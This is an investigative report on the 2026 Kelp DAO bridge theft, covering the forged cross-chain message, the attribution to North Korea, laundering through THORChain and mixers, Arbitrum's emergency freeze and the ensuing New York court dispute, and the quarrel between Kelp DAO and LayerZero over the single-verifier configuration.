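LayerZero used that phrase on 19 April and added that nobody had found a vulnerability in the protocol. That is true if "protocol" means the contracts on the blockchains. Runtime Verification, a firm that builds formal models of software, agreed in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the escrow had worked as designed and that the attacker had exploited no bug.

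But Runtime Verification also spelled out the condition on which the design depended. The escrow trusted unconditionally that its one verifier would sign only valid messages. That assumption was expressed in a configuration setting, outside the scope of the contract audits that Kelp DAO had commissioned. (The firm's remark that a "single key" guarded the escrow is wrong, since the verifier needed two signatures, but both signers belonged to one company and the point survives.)

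LayerZero also explains in its May report that the protocol relies exclusively on verifiers to decide whether information from another blockchain is valid. The contracts would therefore have functioned as intended after a forged message for any amount, as long as it came with the right signatures. So it is true that they functioned as intended, but this describes only the parts of the bridge that could not detect a false statement. The verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran, was supposed to detect false statements, but it signed one.

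The lawsuit partly concerns what LayerZero had told Kelp DAO about this risk. According to The Block, Evercrest alleges that LayerZero said the worst a compromised verifier could do was "fail to verify a message correctly". A customer could take that to mean that genuine transfers might get stuck, which is a nuisance, or that false ones might go through, which can empty an escrow. Bryan Pellegrino, LayerZero's co-founder and a defendant, calls the claim "meritless".

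LayerZero also claimed in April that its modular design had confined the attack to a single application. The design did protect applications that required a second, independent verifier, which a bridge with one shared set of verifiers would not have done. But any other application that relied on the LayerZero Labs verifier alone for messages from Unichain would presumably have been vulnerable to the same false data. The attacker may have just chosen the escrow that held the most value among those within reach.

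### What remains missing

The attacker deleted files to hide evidence. Mandiant could study the malicious software only because the node program had crashed and left two records of its memory. From these, Mandiant recovered the part that loaded the rest and a part that monitored the node's traffic. It did not recover the part that determined which answers to change, or the tool that first placed the software in the running program.

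Investigators would most want to see the missing decision-making part because it would show exactly who was meant to receive false answers. Without it, the claim that only the verifier received them rests on the fact that other machines got correct answers, which is good but indirect evidence. The missing part might also show whether the software could forge messages to other applications. LayerZero found that no other application was compromised, but this does not establish whether the attacker could have compromised one.

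The published timeline also has gaps. It lists nothing between 6 and 30 March, so it does not show what the attacker did with the laptop for more than three weeks. It stops at 17:35 UTC on 18 April, so it omits the second forged message. LayerZero has not said publicly when its staff discovered the altered nodes or took the verifier offline. Those times would help settle Kelp DAO's complaint that the bridge's infrastructure kept running after Kelp raised the alarm. None of LayerZero's three accounts names the outside providers or gives the exact rule by which the verifier stopped waiting for them.

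## Who carried out the attack, and how strong is the evidence?

The public evidence points to North Korea. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which investigated the break-in at LayerZero Labs, attribute the theft to the North Korean state with high confidence, but to a specific hacking group, known as TraderTraitor or UNC4899, with only medium confidence. Researchers who traced the attacker's money also linked the theft to North Korea. As of early December 2026, no government had publicly named a culprit, and most of the evidence behind these attributions was unpublished.

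### High confidence in the country, medium in the group

Within days of the theft, LayerZero said "preliminary indicators" suggested a state actor, "likely DPRK's [North Korea's] Lazarus Group", in a statement quoted by SpaceWar (2026). LayerZero Labs gave two confidence levels a month later, in the main text of its 18 May report.

The company was less careful in the summary at the front of that report. It wrote that Mandiant, CrowdStrike and independent researchers "all attribute" the attack to TraderTraitor, and gave no confidence level. LayerZero Labs' web page announcing the report reproduces only the summary, so anyone who read only that page would have taken the group's identity as settled.

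LayerZero does not define its confidence levels. In intelligence work, high confidence usually means that good evidence from several sources agrees, and medium confidence means that the evidence is credible but leaves room for another explanation. On that reading, the two firms consider the evidence that the attacker was North Korean strong, but think a different North Korean team could have been responsible.

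The report also uses "high confidence" for TraderTraitor's ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. That rating does not cover whether TraderTraitor carried out this theft.

### Lazarus Group and TraderTraitor

"Lazarus Group" is an older name that many people use for North Korean state hackers in general. TraderTraitor is a narrower label for those who mainly steal cryptocurrency. *Nach Kelp-Hack* (Adrian, 2026) describes TraderTraitor as a subgroup of Lazarus. LayerZero's April and May attributions are therefore compatible, and the May one is more specific.

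Other sources use the names differently. In an earlier warning, covered in Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds*, the FBI treated TraderTraitor, Lazarus Group and "APT38" as names for the same hackers. The security firm CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* instead lists APT38 as an alias of a separate North Korean cluster whose members pose as investors to approach company founders.

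Part of the confusion arises because security firms name groups they observe from outside. Each firm gives a name to a set of intrusions that share tools, servers or habits, and different firms may group the intrusions differently. LayerZero lists "Jade Sleet" and "Pressure Chollima" as other names for UNC4899. None of these names corresponds to a known list of members, which is one reason it is harder to attribute a theft to a group than to a country.

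### The forensic findings

CrowdStrike and Mandiant had material that outsiders lacked, including the malware from the developer's laptop and what survived of the software that altered the nodes. Such material can link an intrusion to a group if the malware or its control servers match those from earlier cases. It is also the most direct evidence of who broke in, because a blockchain records only what accounts did.

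LayerZero published the firms' conclusions but little of their reasoning. It described what the malware could do and released technical identifiers that other security firms can compare with their own collections, so outsiders can check that the malware exists. It did not say which features pointed to North Korea, or whether investigators had seen the same malware in an earlier TraderTraitor case. Outsiders therefore have to take the link to North Korea largely on trust.

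The attacker connected through commercial VPN services, which hide a user's location, so investigators probably can't learn much from the login records about where the attacker was. The decision-making part of the node software is also still missing, so nobody can compare it with known North Korean tools.

### The attacker's first funds

The account that delivered the forged message got its ether for transaction fees through Tornado Cash. Whoever used the account must have worked with whoever altered the nodes, since both needed the same forged message. The source of the ether is therefore also evidence about who altered the nodes.

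Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools deposits from many people and lets each of them withdraw to a new address, so the ledger doesn't directly link deposits to withdrawals. Investigators try to recover the links by "de-mixing", which typically means matching deposits to withdrawals by their amounts, their timing and what the addresses do afterwards. This produces a probable match, which is more convincing when few other people were using the mixer or when several withdrawals fit the same pattern.

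Two independent researchers, tanuki42 and tayvano, traced the attacker's first funds back through a mixer. According to LayerZero Labs, the trail led to addresses that investigators had previously linked to payments for TraderTraitor's infrastructure. If so, money from the people who paid for that infrastructure also helped fund this theft. That would be good evidence for TraderTraitor in particular, and better than a general similarity of method. But it depends on the match between the mixer deposit and withdrawal, and on the earlier work that tied the payment addresses to the group, and LayerZero's report explains neither.

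TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) gives a separate trace. TRM, a company that tracks cryptocurrency for investigators and exchanges, followed the initial funding to two sources:

- Part of it went back as far as 2018, to a Bitcoin wallet controlled by Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker. US prosecutors indicted Wu in 2023 for laundering money that Lazarus had stolen.
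- Other funds came "more directly" from the theft from BTCTurk, a cryptocurrency exchange, which TRM also attributes to TraderTraitor.

The Wu connection is weak evidence by itself because a broker deals with many customers and money can change hands many times in eight years. The BTCTurk connection is stronger because fewer people would have had access to the proceeds of a recent theft, but it is only as reliable as the attribution of that theft. TRM gives no confidence level and does not list the transactions.

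TRM's article repeats LayerZero's April description of how the nodes were altered, which the May report corrected. TRM therefore probably reached its view without the forensic findings, which makes that view a useful second opinion. It is less independent of the views of tanuki42 and tayvano, because all three started from the same public ledger and had to rely on earlier judgments about which addresses were North Korean. An error in those judgments could have misled all three.

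### Resemblance to earlier thefts

TraderTraitor's best-known earlier case is the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to the group. According to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026), the hackers got in through the laptop of a software developer at one of Bybit's suppliers and stole the developer's credentials.

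The Kelp DAO theft began in much the same way, with a developer at LayerZero, the company whose verifier Kelp relied on. It also resembles a 2024 theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that a hacker persuaded the target to download malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test. The malicious project that the LayerZero developer downloaded had "candidate" in its name, which would fit a fake job test, but LayerZero has not said what the pretext was.

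In an early report, Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Blamed for $290m KelpDAO Crypto Heist*, an outside expert, Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane, recognized a North Korean pattern of "patient intrusion, manipulation of trust, and detection suppression". His comment appeared alongside LayerZero's own account of the attack, and he cited no other evidence, so it shows that the account was plausible but does little to confirm it.

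Resemblance is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because other criminals can read about a successful method and copy it. It is even less useful for telling North Korean groups apart, since several of them deceive employees. The Drift theft of 1 April involved months of deception, including in-person meetings, and TRM attributes it to North Korean hackers outside TraderTraitor. The US Justice Department has described another North Korean campaign that used fake video meetings and increasingly targeted software developers, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026).

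TRM also relied on the laundering route, which resembled the one used after the Bybit theft. But TRM says that Chinese intermediaries, not the North Koreans, handled almost all of the laundering at that stage. The route may therefore be better evidence of who laundered the money than of who stole it, although it would still be evidence of North Korean involvement if those launderers worked mainly for North Korea.

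According to LayerZero, tanuki42 and tayvano found the attacker's conduct on the ledger "highly deliberate" and typical of TraderTraitor. But the attacker left about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, where a council used its emergency powers to freeze it. TRM calls leaving it there almost inexplicable. An experienced group can make an expensive mistake, so this does not rule out TraderTraitor, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the attacker's style as evidence.

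### Who benefits from the attribution

LayerZero Labs hired CrowdStrike and Mandiant, whose work included attributing the attack and improving the company's security. It also hired zeroShadow, which helped track and seize the stolen tokens and supplied what LayerZero calls "corroborating attribution", without details. A company that has been hacked has a reason to prefer a formidable foreign state as the culprit, because the breach then looks harder to prevent.

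This is a reason to be cautious about the unpublished reasoning, but probably not to reject the conclusion. CrowdStrike and Mandiant would damage their standing with other clients if they invented an attribution, and a firm trying to please LayerZero would be unlikely to insist on "medium". TRM reached the same conclusion from the ledger. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid, another security firm, also ties the theft to North Korean groups.

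Aave had the opposite incentive, because people who hold US court judgments against North Korea were trying to claim the ether frozen on Arbitrum, and their claim depended on North Korea having stolen it. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reported that Aave told a US court in early May that the attribution was unproven speculation. LayerZero had by then published only its April statement on the matter, which referred to "preliminary indicators", so the objection was fairer than it would have been two weeks later. Aave also argued that a thief would not own the ether in any case, so it did not need to show that somebody else was responsible.

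### No public attribution by a government

No government is known to have publicly attributed the Kelp DAO theft, imposed sanctions over it or charged anyone with it. The closest thing to an official view is a second-hand account from Arbitrum's Security Council. In a statement quoted by Adrian, the council said when it froze the ether in April that it had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity". It did not name the agency or the suspect. LayerZero Labs says it has been working with law enforcement, but it does not name an agency either.

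The FBI has been much quicker in other cases. It named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft. When hackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days later, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. The Binance theft was more than 20 times the size of Kelp DAO's, so Kelp DAO's was not the largest cryptocurrency theft of 2026. On 23 November, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture case over part of the Binance money. It does not mention Kelp DAO.

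Official silence is weak evidence against North Korean involvement. The Bybit and Binance thefts were far larger, and the FBI used both alerts to ask companies to help block the stolen money. The FBI took months to publicly name TraderTraitor for the DMM Bitcoin theft, which was about as large as Kelp DAO's. Officials may hold evidence they don't want to reveal during an open investigation. For now, though, the case against North Korea rests on the findings of private firms and researchers, and no court has tested it.

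### Whether the attacker used AI

There is no public evidence that the attacker used AI, and LayerZero's May report does not mention it. The Star's *AI-hacking threat pushes US$130bil crypto sector to the brink* (2026) reports that Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who now works for TRM, "highly" suspects that North Korea used AI to engineer both the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts. His reason was that the methods were new for North Korea. The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026) reports that other researchers inferred AI use from the sudden rise in thefts that April. Neither argument offers evidence specific to this attack. Carlsen's argument also conflicts with attributing the theft to North Korea because it resembles earlier North Korean thefts, since that attribution depends on the methods being familiar.

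## Where did the stolen money go, and who claims what was frozen?

The attacker turned the stolen rsETH into about 106,500 ether, worth some $242 million, mostly by borrowing against the rsETH and never repaying. On 21 April 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, one of the networks involved, froze 30,766 of that ether. The attacker moved the other 75,700 or so and laundered nearly all of it. People who hold US court judgments against North Korea now claim the frozen ether in a federal court in New York. The latest known ruling, from May, did not decide who owns it.

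### Why the attacker borrowed instead of selling

The attacker held 18.5% of all rsETH, far more than buyers could absorb in an afternoon. Much of the trading in tokens like rsETH takes place in pools, which are contracts that hold two tokens and set a price from the ratio between them. In the simplest kind, the contract keeps the product of the two balances constant. Someone who sells *s* rsETH into a pool of *R* rsETH and *E* ether then receives, before fees:

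*ether received = E × s ÷ (R + s)*

A hypothetical pool might hold 10,000 rsETH and 10,700 ether, matching the normal rate of 1.07 ether per rsETH. Someone selling 100 rsETH would get about 1.06 ether for each. Someone selling 116,500 would get 9,854 ether in total, less than 0.09 for each, and would nearly empty the pool of ether.

Kelp DAO's own contracts would have paid the full rate, but only after a wait, and Kelp DAO soon paused withdrawals.

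The attacker avoided both problems by borrowing. A lending service such as Aave accepts a token as collateral, values it at a price from an outside feed and lends up to a fixed share of that value. Even a huge deposit doesn't push the price down, because nothing is sold. stock3 gives this as the reason the attacker borrowed. The stolen rsETH tokens were genuine, so the lending contracts couldn't distinguish them from any others.

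Borrowers ordinarily repay because their collateral is worth more than the loan, but this attacker had paid nothing for the collateral and could abandon it. In effect, the lenders unknowingly bought the stolen rsETH at a discount. Depositors then rushed to withdraw from Aave and other lending services, U.Today reported.

### What the attacker got for the rsETH

Arkham, a company that traces cryptocurrency, published figures for the conversion within days. The first two rows below come from U.Today's summary of those figures, and the rest are calculations.

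| Route | rsETH put in | Ether and similar tokens taken out | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from Aave and Compound | $269.74 million | $228.21 million | 84.6 |
| Swaps | $15.34 million | $14.51 million | 94.6 |
| Total | $285.08 million | $242.72 million | 85.1 |

The swaps brought in more per token than the loans, but they covered only about 5% of the rsETH. Arkham valued the whole theft at $293.7 million, so about $8.6 million of rsETH (some 3,400 tokens) appears in neither row.

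Arkham found that the attacker then held $242.18 million in ether, about half a million dollars less than the total taken out. The attacker had borrowed partly in wstETH, a token for staked ether, and would have lost a little in converting it. Price changes could also explain the gap.

Other analysts' figures differ mainly because they count different things. Galaxy Research (2026) estimated that the attacker borrowed $236 million from Aave, Compound and a third lending service, Euler. Arkham listed Euler among the swaps, so counting Euler's share as loans would narrow the $8 million gap between the two estimates and might close it. stock3's figure of about $190 million covers Aave alone. Subtracting it from Arkham's total leaves about $38 million for Compound, though the two sources may have used different prices.

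Counting in ether avoids the price problem. The 30,766 ether frozen on Arbitrum and the 75,700 that the attacker later moved on Ethereum add up to 106,466. At about $2,310 per ether, the price when the council acted, that total was worth $246 million, within 2% of Arkham's figure.

### How Arbitrum took the ether without the attacker's key

Arbitrum, one of the cheaper networks, records the results of its transactions on Ethereum. The attacker probably bridged rsETH to Arbitrum and borrowed the 30,766 ether there. The attacker had sent about a third of the stolen rsETH to Arbitrum, which Galaxy Research names as one of the two main networks on which the attacker borrowed. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), instead describes the ether itself as having been bridged to Arbitrum.

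Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token, known collectively as the Arbitrum DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), govern the network by voting. They also elect a 12-member Security Council for emergencies. If nine members sign, the council can replace the network's core contracts immediately, without a DAO vote.

Normally only someone with an address's private key can move the ether in it, and the council did not have the attacker's key. It used its power over the contracts instead. One of them, the inbox, sits on Ethereum and passes messages to Arbitrum, along with the address of whoever sent them. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), sets out what it did:

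1. It replaced the inbox with a version that could name any address as the sender of a message.
2. It sent a message in the name of the attacker's address, ordering the transfer of 30,765.67 ether to a holding address.
3. It put the original inbox back.

All this happened in one indivisible operation, so nobody else could use the inbox while it was altered. Only a further action by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

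Like the theft, the council's method relied on a contract acting on a message that its named sender had never sent. But ARB holders had given the council authority over the inbox, and the council disclosed what it had done.

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* puts the freeze at 11:26 pm US Eastern time on 20 April. The council's notice gives the same hour on 21 April, but the earlier date must be right because Arbitrum announced the freeze late on the night of Monday 20 April. The notice may have combined the Eastern hour with the UTC date, since the freeze took place at 03:26 UTC on 21 April. The council could have frozen the ether during most of the 58 hours between the theft and the freeze.

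How the council decided to act is less clear than how it carried out the decision. Arbitrum contributors prepared the operation, and council members checked it before signing. The council's public statement credited law enforcement with input, but the forum notice does not mention that input or give reasons for acting. Arbitrum also said the action had not affected any other user, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*.

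### Should nine people be able to do this?

Most of the people who replied to the notice supported the freeze. Several also worried about what it had revealed.

Supporters mainly argued that the freeze had to happen quickly. One wrote that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing the ether. The attacker's handling of the rest of the money supports this, since they left it untouched for more than two days and moved it soon after the freeze. A public vote would have given the same warning while the attacker still controlled the ether on Arbitrum. Another supporter pointed out that the council's powers were public, so no Arbitrum user could claim to have been misled.

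Robby Greenfield, of the website tokedex, thought the freeze was right but objected to the lack of limits on the council. The council had shown that it could act as any address that deals with Arbitrum through Ethereum, and its power to replace contracts does not restrict that ability to stolen money. Greenfield asked what would stop the council from adding the function again for another purpose, and when Arbitrum planned to give up the power. Other commenters asked for a published policy on which events justify an emergency action, who may request one and what the council must report afterwards.

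One reply defended the freeze as a narrow power used openly, since the council could move the ether but not spend it. That describes how the council behaved, which isn't quite the same as a limit on what it can do. The requirement for a further vote gives some protection to whoever turns out to own the ether. It helps less if the council takes someone's ether by mistake, because that person would have to persuade thousands of strangers to give it back.

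The same commenter said that a freeze within hours would mean the system had worked well, but that if it took days, Arbitrum should review its monitoring or the number of signatures needed. The freeze took 58 hours, which is a poor result by that standard, and the council was lucky that the attacker had left the ether in place.

On 30 October 2026, the day after the much larger theft from the exchange Binance, the council took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from an address tied to that theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news report. Together they were worth about $31 million at early November prices. As in April, the council moved the tokens with a temporary change to the inbox, but it acted faster this time. Both cases involved large thefts from other people, and neither shows the council using this power in a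 doubtful case.

### The ether that got away

The other 75,700 ether, worth about $175 million, was on Ethereum, where no council has a comparable power. Frances (2026) reports in *Kelp DAO Exploiter Allegedly Laundered $80 Million in ETH Through THORChain* that Arkham saw the attacker send 50,700 of it to one new address and 25,000 to another. Frances dates these transfers to 22 April, but a post reproduced in the article dates them to Tuesday 21 April, the day of the freeze.

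From there much of the money went through THORChain, a service that swaps currencies between blockchains, in this case mostly ether for bitcoin. Users don't have to identify themselves, and the people who run its servers cannot freeze or reverse an individual swap. That made it useful to the thief after one network had confiscated 30,766 ether. The investigator ZachXBT had identified some of the first transfers, about $1.5 million in three THORChain swaps and $78,000 through Umbra, a privacy service on Ethereum.

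By 22 April the estimate of laundered ether had reached $80 million, nearly half of what the attacker had left. Frances warned that no second forensic firm had confirmed it. THORChain's trading volume rose to $394 million in 24 hours, from a usual level below $35 million, but this increase was more than four times the estimate. Either the attacker had moved much more than $80 million or other people were also trading heavily, so the increase does little to confirm the estimate.

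According to a later report, The Defiant's *Kelp DAO Hacker Has Laundered Nearly All $220M in Unfrozen Funds*, blockchain traces showed that the attacker had used THORChain, Umbra, the mixer Tornado Cash and Wasabi, a Bitcoin wallet that mixes its users' coins. Only about $1.7 million remained in the original wallet.

The figure of $220 million is probably too high. It seems to come from subtracting the $71 million frozen on Arbitrum from the $292 million stolen, which gives $221 million. But the $292 million is the value of the rsETH, and the attacker got only about 85% of that value for it. Subtracting the frozen ether from what the attacker held leaves about $171 million on Arkham's figures, close to the $175 million that moved on Ethereum. The 75,700 ether would be worth $220 million only if the price rose to about $2,900.

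The council's freeze recovered 24% of the value of the stolen rsETH, or 29% of the ether the attacker had to launder. No later seizure of the attacker's ether is publicly known. Investigators can sometimes trace money through a mixer, as they did with the attacker's first funds, but they can recover it only if it reaches a company or network that is able and willing to freeze it.

### Who claims the frozen ether

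Courts had little power over the ether while it sat in the attacker's address. The freeze put it under the control of a known organization, so other people could make a claim to it. Arbitrum's voters were already preparing to send it to DeFi United, the recovery coalition, when lawyers became involved.

On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid US judgments against North Korea served legal papers on the Arbitrum DAO through its public forum, because a DAO has no office to deliver them to. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a discussion of the proposal to release the ether, wrote that the federal court for the Southern District of New York had authorized service of a restraining notice and three writs of execution. A restraining notice forbids whoever holds a debtor's property from transferring it. A writ of execution orders an officer to take property and use it to pay a judgment.

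Several news reports called the notice a court ruling, which overstates it. Glitchwire's *Aave LLC Files Emergency Motion to Vacate Restraining Notice Blocking $71 Million* explains that under New York law a creditor can freeze assets by serving such a notice, without first winning a new order. The judge had allowed the creditors to serve the DAO but had not decided that the ether belonged to North Korea. Still, anyone who ignores such a notice risks being held in contempt of court.

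The creditors rely on three judgments:

- *Kim v. Democratic People's Republic of Korea* dates from April 2015. ForkLog's *New York Court Bars Arbitrum from Unfreezing 30,000 Stolen ETH* describes the plaintiffs as relatives of a man who died after a North Korean abduction, and puts their award at over $300 million.
- *Calderon-Cardona v. DPRK* concerns North Korea's support for Japanese terrorist groups. The award was $378 million, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*.
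- *Kaplan v. Hezbollah* concerns weapons that North Korea sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Bankless gives $169 million.

MEXC puts the three claims at more than $877 million in total before interest, which implies about $330 million for the Kim family. Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a docket page since updated, lists $696 million. On either figure, the frozen ether would cover less than half of what the creditors are owed.

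Law360 dates the New York case to 20 November 2025, five months before the theft, so the creditors were already looking for North Korean property when Arbitrum froze ether that might qualify. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* describes posts in which the security researcher Taylor Monahan said that the creditors' law firm, Gerstein Harrow, had also tried to claim frozen cryptocurrency from a 2023 bridge theft that investigators attributed to North Korea. In that case the US government had already begun its own action, which observers expected to return the money to the victims. Monahan is a member of the Security Council that froze the Kelp DAO ether, and so is not a neutral source.

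The claimants may include more than the holders of the three judgments. In *Letter-Motion to Consolidate 25-mc-527 with other related actions*, creditors asked Judge Margaret Garnett to join the Kim case with others. They said they held judgments against North Korea, Iran or both, and several of the cases they listed name only Iran in their titles.

### Does a thief own what he borrows?

US law normally protects a foreign state's property from seizure. The creditors rely on exceptions for victims of terrorism in two statutes, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, according to Index.vn's *Manhattan Court Allows Transfer of $71 Million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*. The second act lets people with terrorism judgments collect from the responsible party's assets if the US government has blocked them. To use either statute, the creditors have to connect the ether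 to North Korea. They argue that the proceeds are North Korean property because North Korea's Lazarus Group carried out the theft.

Aave LLC, which develops the Aave software, opposed the claim by North Korea's creditors. On 4 May it filed an emergency motion with a 29-page memorandum (yyctrader, *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*). It disputed the attribution of the theft to North Korea and also argued that a thief does not own what he steals. Its founder, Stani Kulechov, compared the attacker to a robber who takes diamonds from a jewellery shop, according to The Block. On this view, the ether never became North Korea's, so its creditors can't collect it.

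The principle is old and fits the stolen rsETH well, but it fits the ether less well. The attacker borrowed most of the ether from lending contracts, against collateral and under the contracts' own rules, rather than taking it from a vault. A borrower usually owns the borrowed money and owes a debt in return. Aave can answer that a loan obtained with stolen collateral is a fraud, and that the lenders should be able to undo it. That may well be enough, but it is a different argument from the one about the diamonds, and it raises the question of whether the ether belongs to the lenders or to the people whose rsETH lost its backing.

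Aave also warned that nobody would step in to stop a thief if Good Samaritans were sued for helping, Gilbert reported for DL News. The point has some force, because the creditors had no claim on the ether until the council rescued it. But the creditors are families who won their cases years ago and have collected little from a government that ignores US courts. They asked the court to keep the ether frozen so that they could collect, Law360 reports.

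### The order of 8 May

Aave asked Judge Garnett to cancel the notice or, failing that, to make the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million, more than four times the value of the ether. The bond would compensate the owners if the freeze turned out to be wrongful. The judge gave the creditors until noon on 5 May to reply and scheduled a hearing for the next morning.

The judge changed the terms of the restraining notice in a two-page order on 8 May, according to Index.vn's *Arbitrum DAO Cleared to Move 30,766 ETH to Aave LLC*. The Arbitrum DAO could vote to send the ether to a wallet that Aave controlled, and anyone who proposed or voted for the transfer "shall not be in violation of the Restraining Notice". In return, Aave agreed to be bound by the notice as if the creditors had served it on Aave directly.

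The promise to voters addressed a problem specific to DAOs. ForkLog reports that the creditors' papers treat the Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable. Someone who voted with a few ARB tokens might therefore have worried about answering to a federal court. Aave's promise protected the creditors by keeping the ether under the same restriction after it changed hands.

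Arbitrum's voters strongly favoured releasing the frozen ether. Glitchwire reports more than 99% support for sending it to DeFi United, and MEXC reports 182.2 million ARB in favour, or nearly 91%. The figures probably come from two stages of the DAO's process. MEXC describes the 91% as a share of total voting power, but it must be a share of votes cast, since about 10 billion ARB exist.

Both sides could accept the order because it decided so little. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* calls it procedural and says it leaves open whether the creditors can seize the ether. To settle that, the court would have to decide whether North Korea ever had a legal interest in the ether, and perhaps whether North Korea was behind the theft. To prove that North Korea was behind it, the creditors would probably need the security firms' unpublished evidence.

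As of early December 2026, no later ruling is publicly known. Aave's promise lasts until the court cancels or changes the notice, or the notice expires. Glitchwire reports that such a notice lasts at most one year, so unless the creditors obtain further relief, the restriction on the ether would end around 1 May 2027.

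## Why did one verifier's approval suffice, and who is responsible?

One approval sufficed because Kelp DAO's settings for the route from Unichain to Ethereum named only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs. Neither company disputes this. LayerZero says Kelp DAO weakened a stronger setting and ignored advice to use several verifiers. Kelp DAO says it followed LayerZero's documents with the approval of LayerZero's staff. The public evidence supports parts of both accounts. Evercrest, the company behind Kelp DAO, sued LayerZero in British Columbia on 24 September 2026, but no court has made findings yet.

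### Who controlled the setting

An application on LayerZero appoints an account, called its delegate, to choose the verifiers for each channel. LayerZero Labs identifies Kelp DAO's delegate as an ordinary account, which has a single private key. Whoever held that key could reduce the number of verifiers without anyone else's approval. By contrast, Kelp DAO needed signatures from three people to freeze the attacker's address.

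There is no sign that the attacker used this key, or needed to, since one verifier's approval was already enough. But one person could have used it to choose the 1-of-1 setting, and the ledger would not show whether anyone else at Kelp DAO knew.

### Did Kelp DAO remove a verifier?

In its April statement, LayerZero said only that Kelp DAO "chose" a 1-of-1 setting. On 5 May a spokesperson made a more serious charge, that Kelp had "deployed multiDVN and then manually downgraded to a 1/1", according to CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed* (2026). On 18 May LayerZero Labs wrote that the application's owner had changed a 2-of-2 setting to 1-of-1. If so, Kelp DAO removed a protection that would probably have stopped the theft.

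In its report, LayerZero Labs does not date the change, but it links on the same page to one Ethereum transaction, which is presumably the change itself. It also doesn't say whether Kelp DAO had chosen the two earlier verifiers or inherited them from LayerZero's defaults.

Ethereum's ledger records which account changed a setting, when, and to what, but not why or on whose advice. According to Unchained, the researcher Banteg said he could not prove which configuration Kelp DAO originally deployed. He added that LayerZero's default setup was the same one the company criticized after the theft.

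The two accounts may also be compatible. A new channel could have started with two verifiers because LayerZero's defaults named two. Kelp DAO could then have entered a 1-of-1 setting that it copied from LayerZero's examples or that LayerZero's staff had suggested. Kelp DAO would then have removed a verifier, as LayerZero says, while following LayerZero's guidance, as Kelp DAO says. But the ledger would look the same if Kelp DAO had ignored LayerZero's advice.

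### Two meanings of "default"

The companies also use "default" to mean different things. A protocol default is one of LayerZero Labs' fallback settings on the blockchain. A template is an example file that developers copy and edit. Once a developer deploys values copied from a template, those values become the application's own settings and override the protocol default.

Kelp used both senses in its first detailed statement. It said the 1-of-1 setup was in LayerZero's documentation and was "shipped as the default for any new OFT deployment". (OFT is LayerZero's standard for tokens that move between blockchains.)

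The evidence on templates favours Kelp DAO. CoinDesk reported that LayerZero's quickstart guide for these tokens and its official code example on GitHub both listed LayerZero Labs as the required verifier, with no optional ones. Unchained reported that Banteg found another LayerZero quickstart that defaulted to single-source verification on Ethereum, Arbitrum and three other networks.

LayerZero's spokesperson told CoinDesk that any template with a single verifier points to a "DeadDVN". This is a placeholder that rejects every message, so developers have to choose real verifiers before they launch. LayerZero's documentation does describe routes where the only default verifier is a dead one and no message can get through. But the spokesperson's reply doesn't match CoinDesk's description of examples that name LayerZero Labs.

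The reply also doesn't explain how Kelp DAO came to use its setting. Genuine transfers from Unichain were still arriving two days before the theft, so that route had a working verifier. If Kelp DAO did start from a dead placeholder, someone replaced it with the LayerZero Labs verifier without adding a second.

LayerZero has a better case on protocol defaults. Its spokesperson said the defaults included several verifiers on "almost all pathways". But that describes the defaults in May 2026, and Kelp DAO had been making its decisions since early 2024. LayerZero's documentation also warns that a default may include just one verifier and may change without notice. CoinDesk found that in May the documentation still listed the LayerZero Labs verifier as the only one available on at least two networks, Dinari and Skale. An application on those networks could not have added a second verifier from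 the list, but Unichain was not one of them.

### What the documentation advised

In April, LayerZero said that it expressly recommended using several verifiers to everyone who built on the protocol, citing its integration checklist. A version of LayerZero's *Integration Checklist* from before the theft requires developers to configure verifiers themselves on every route. In the same passage, LayerZero says it "maintains a neutral stance" and makes no security assumptions for applications. The passage does not recommend a number of verifiers.

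A company can recommend using several verifiers and stay neutral about which ones, but a developer who read that passage would probably not have concluded that LayerZero firmly opposed using only one.

A later version of LayerZero's configuration guide is much clearer. It tells developers to use at least two required verifiers from different operators in production, and calls its own one-verifier examples "illustrative only". That version dates from after the theft, so it is poor evidence of what Kelp DAO's developers had read in 2024.

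Even the older text made clear that the application had to choose. Kelp DAO can reasonably complain that LayerZero didn't warn it clearly enough about one of the options, but it can't easily claim that it didn't know it had a choice.

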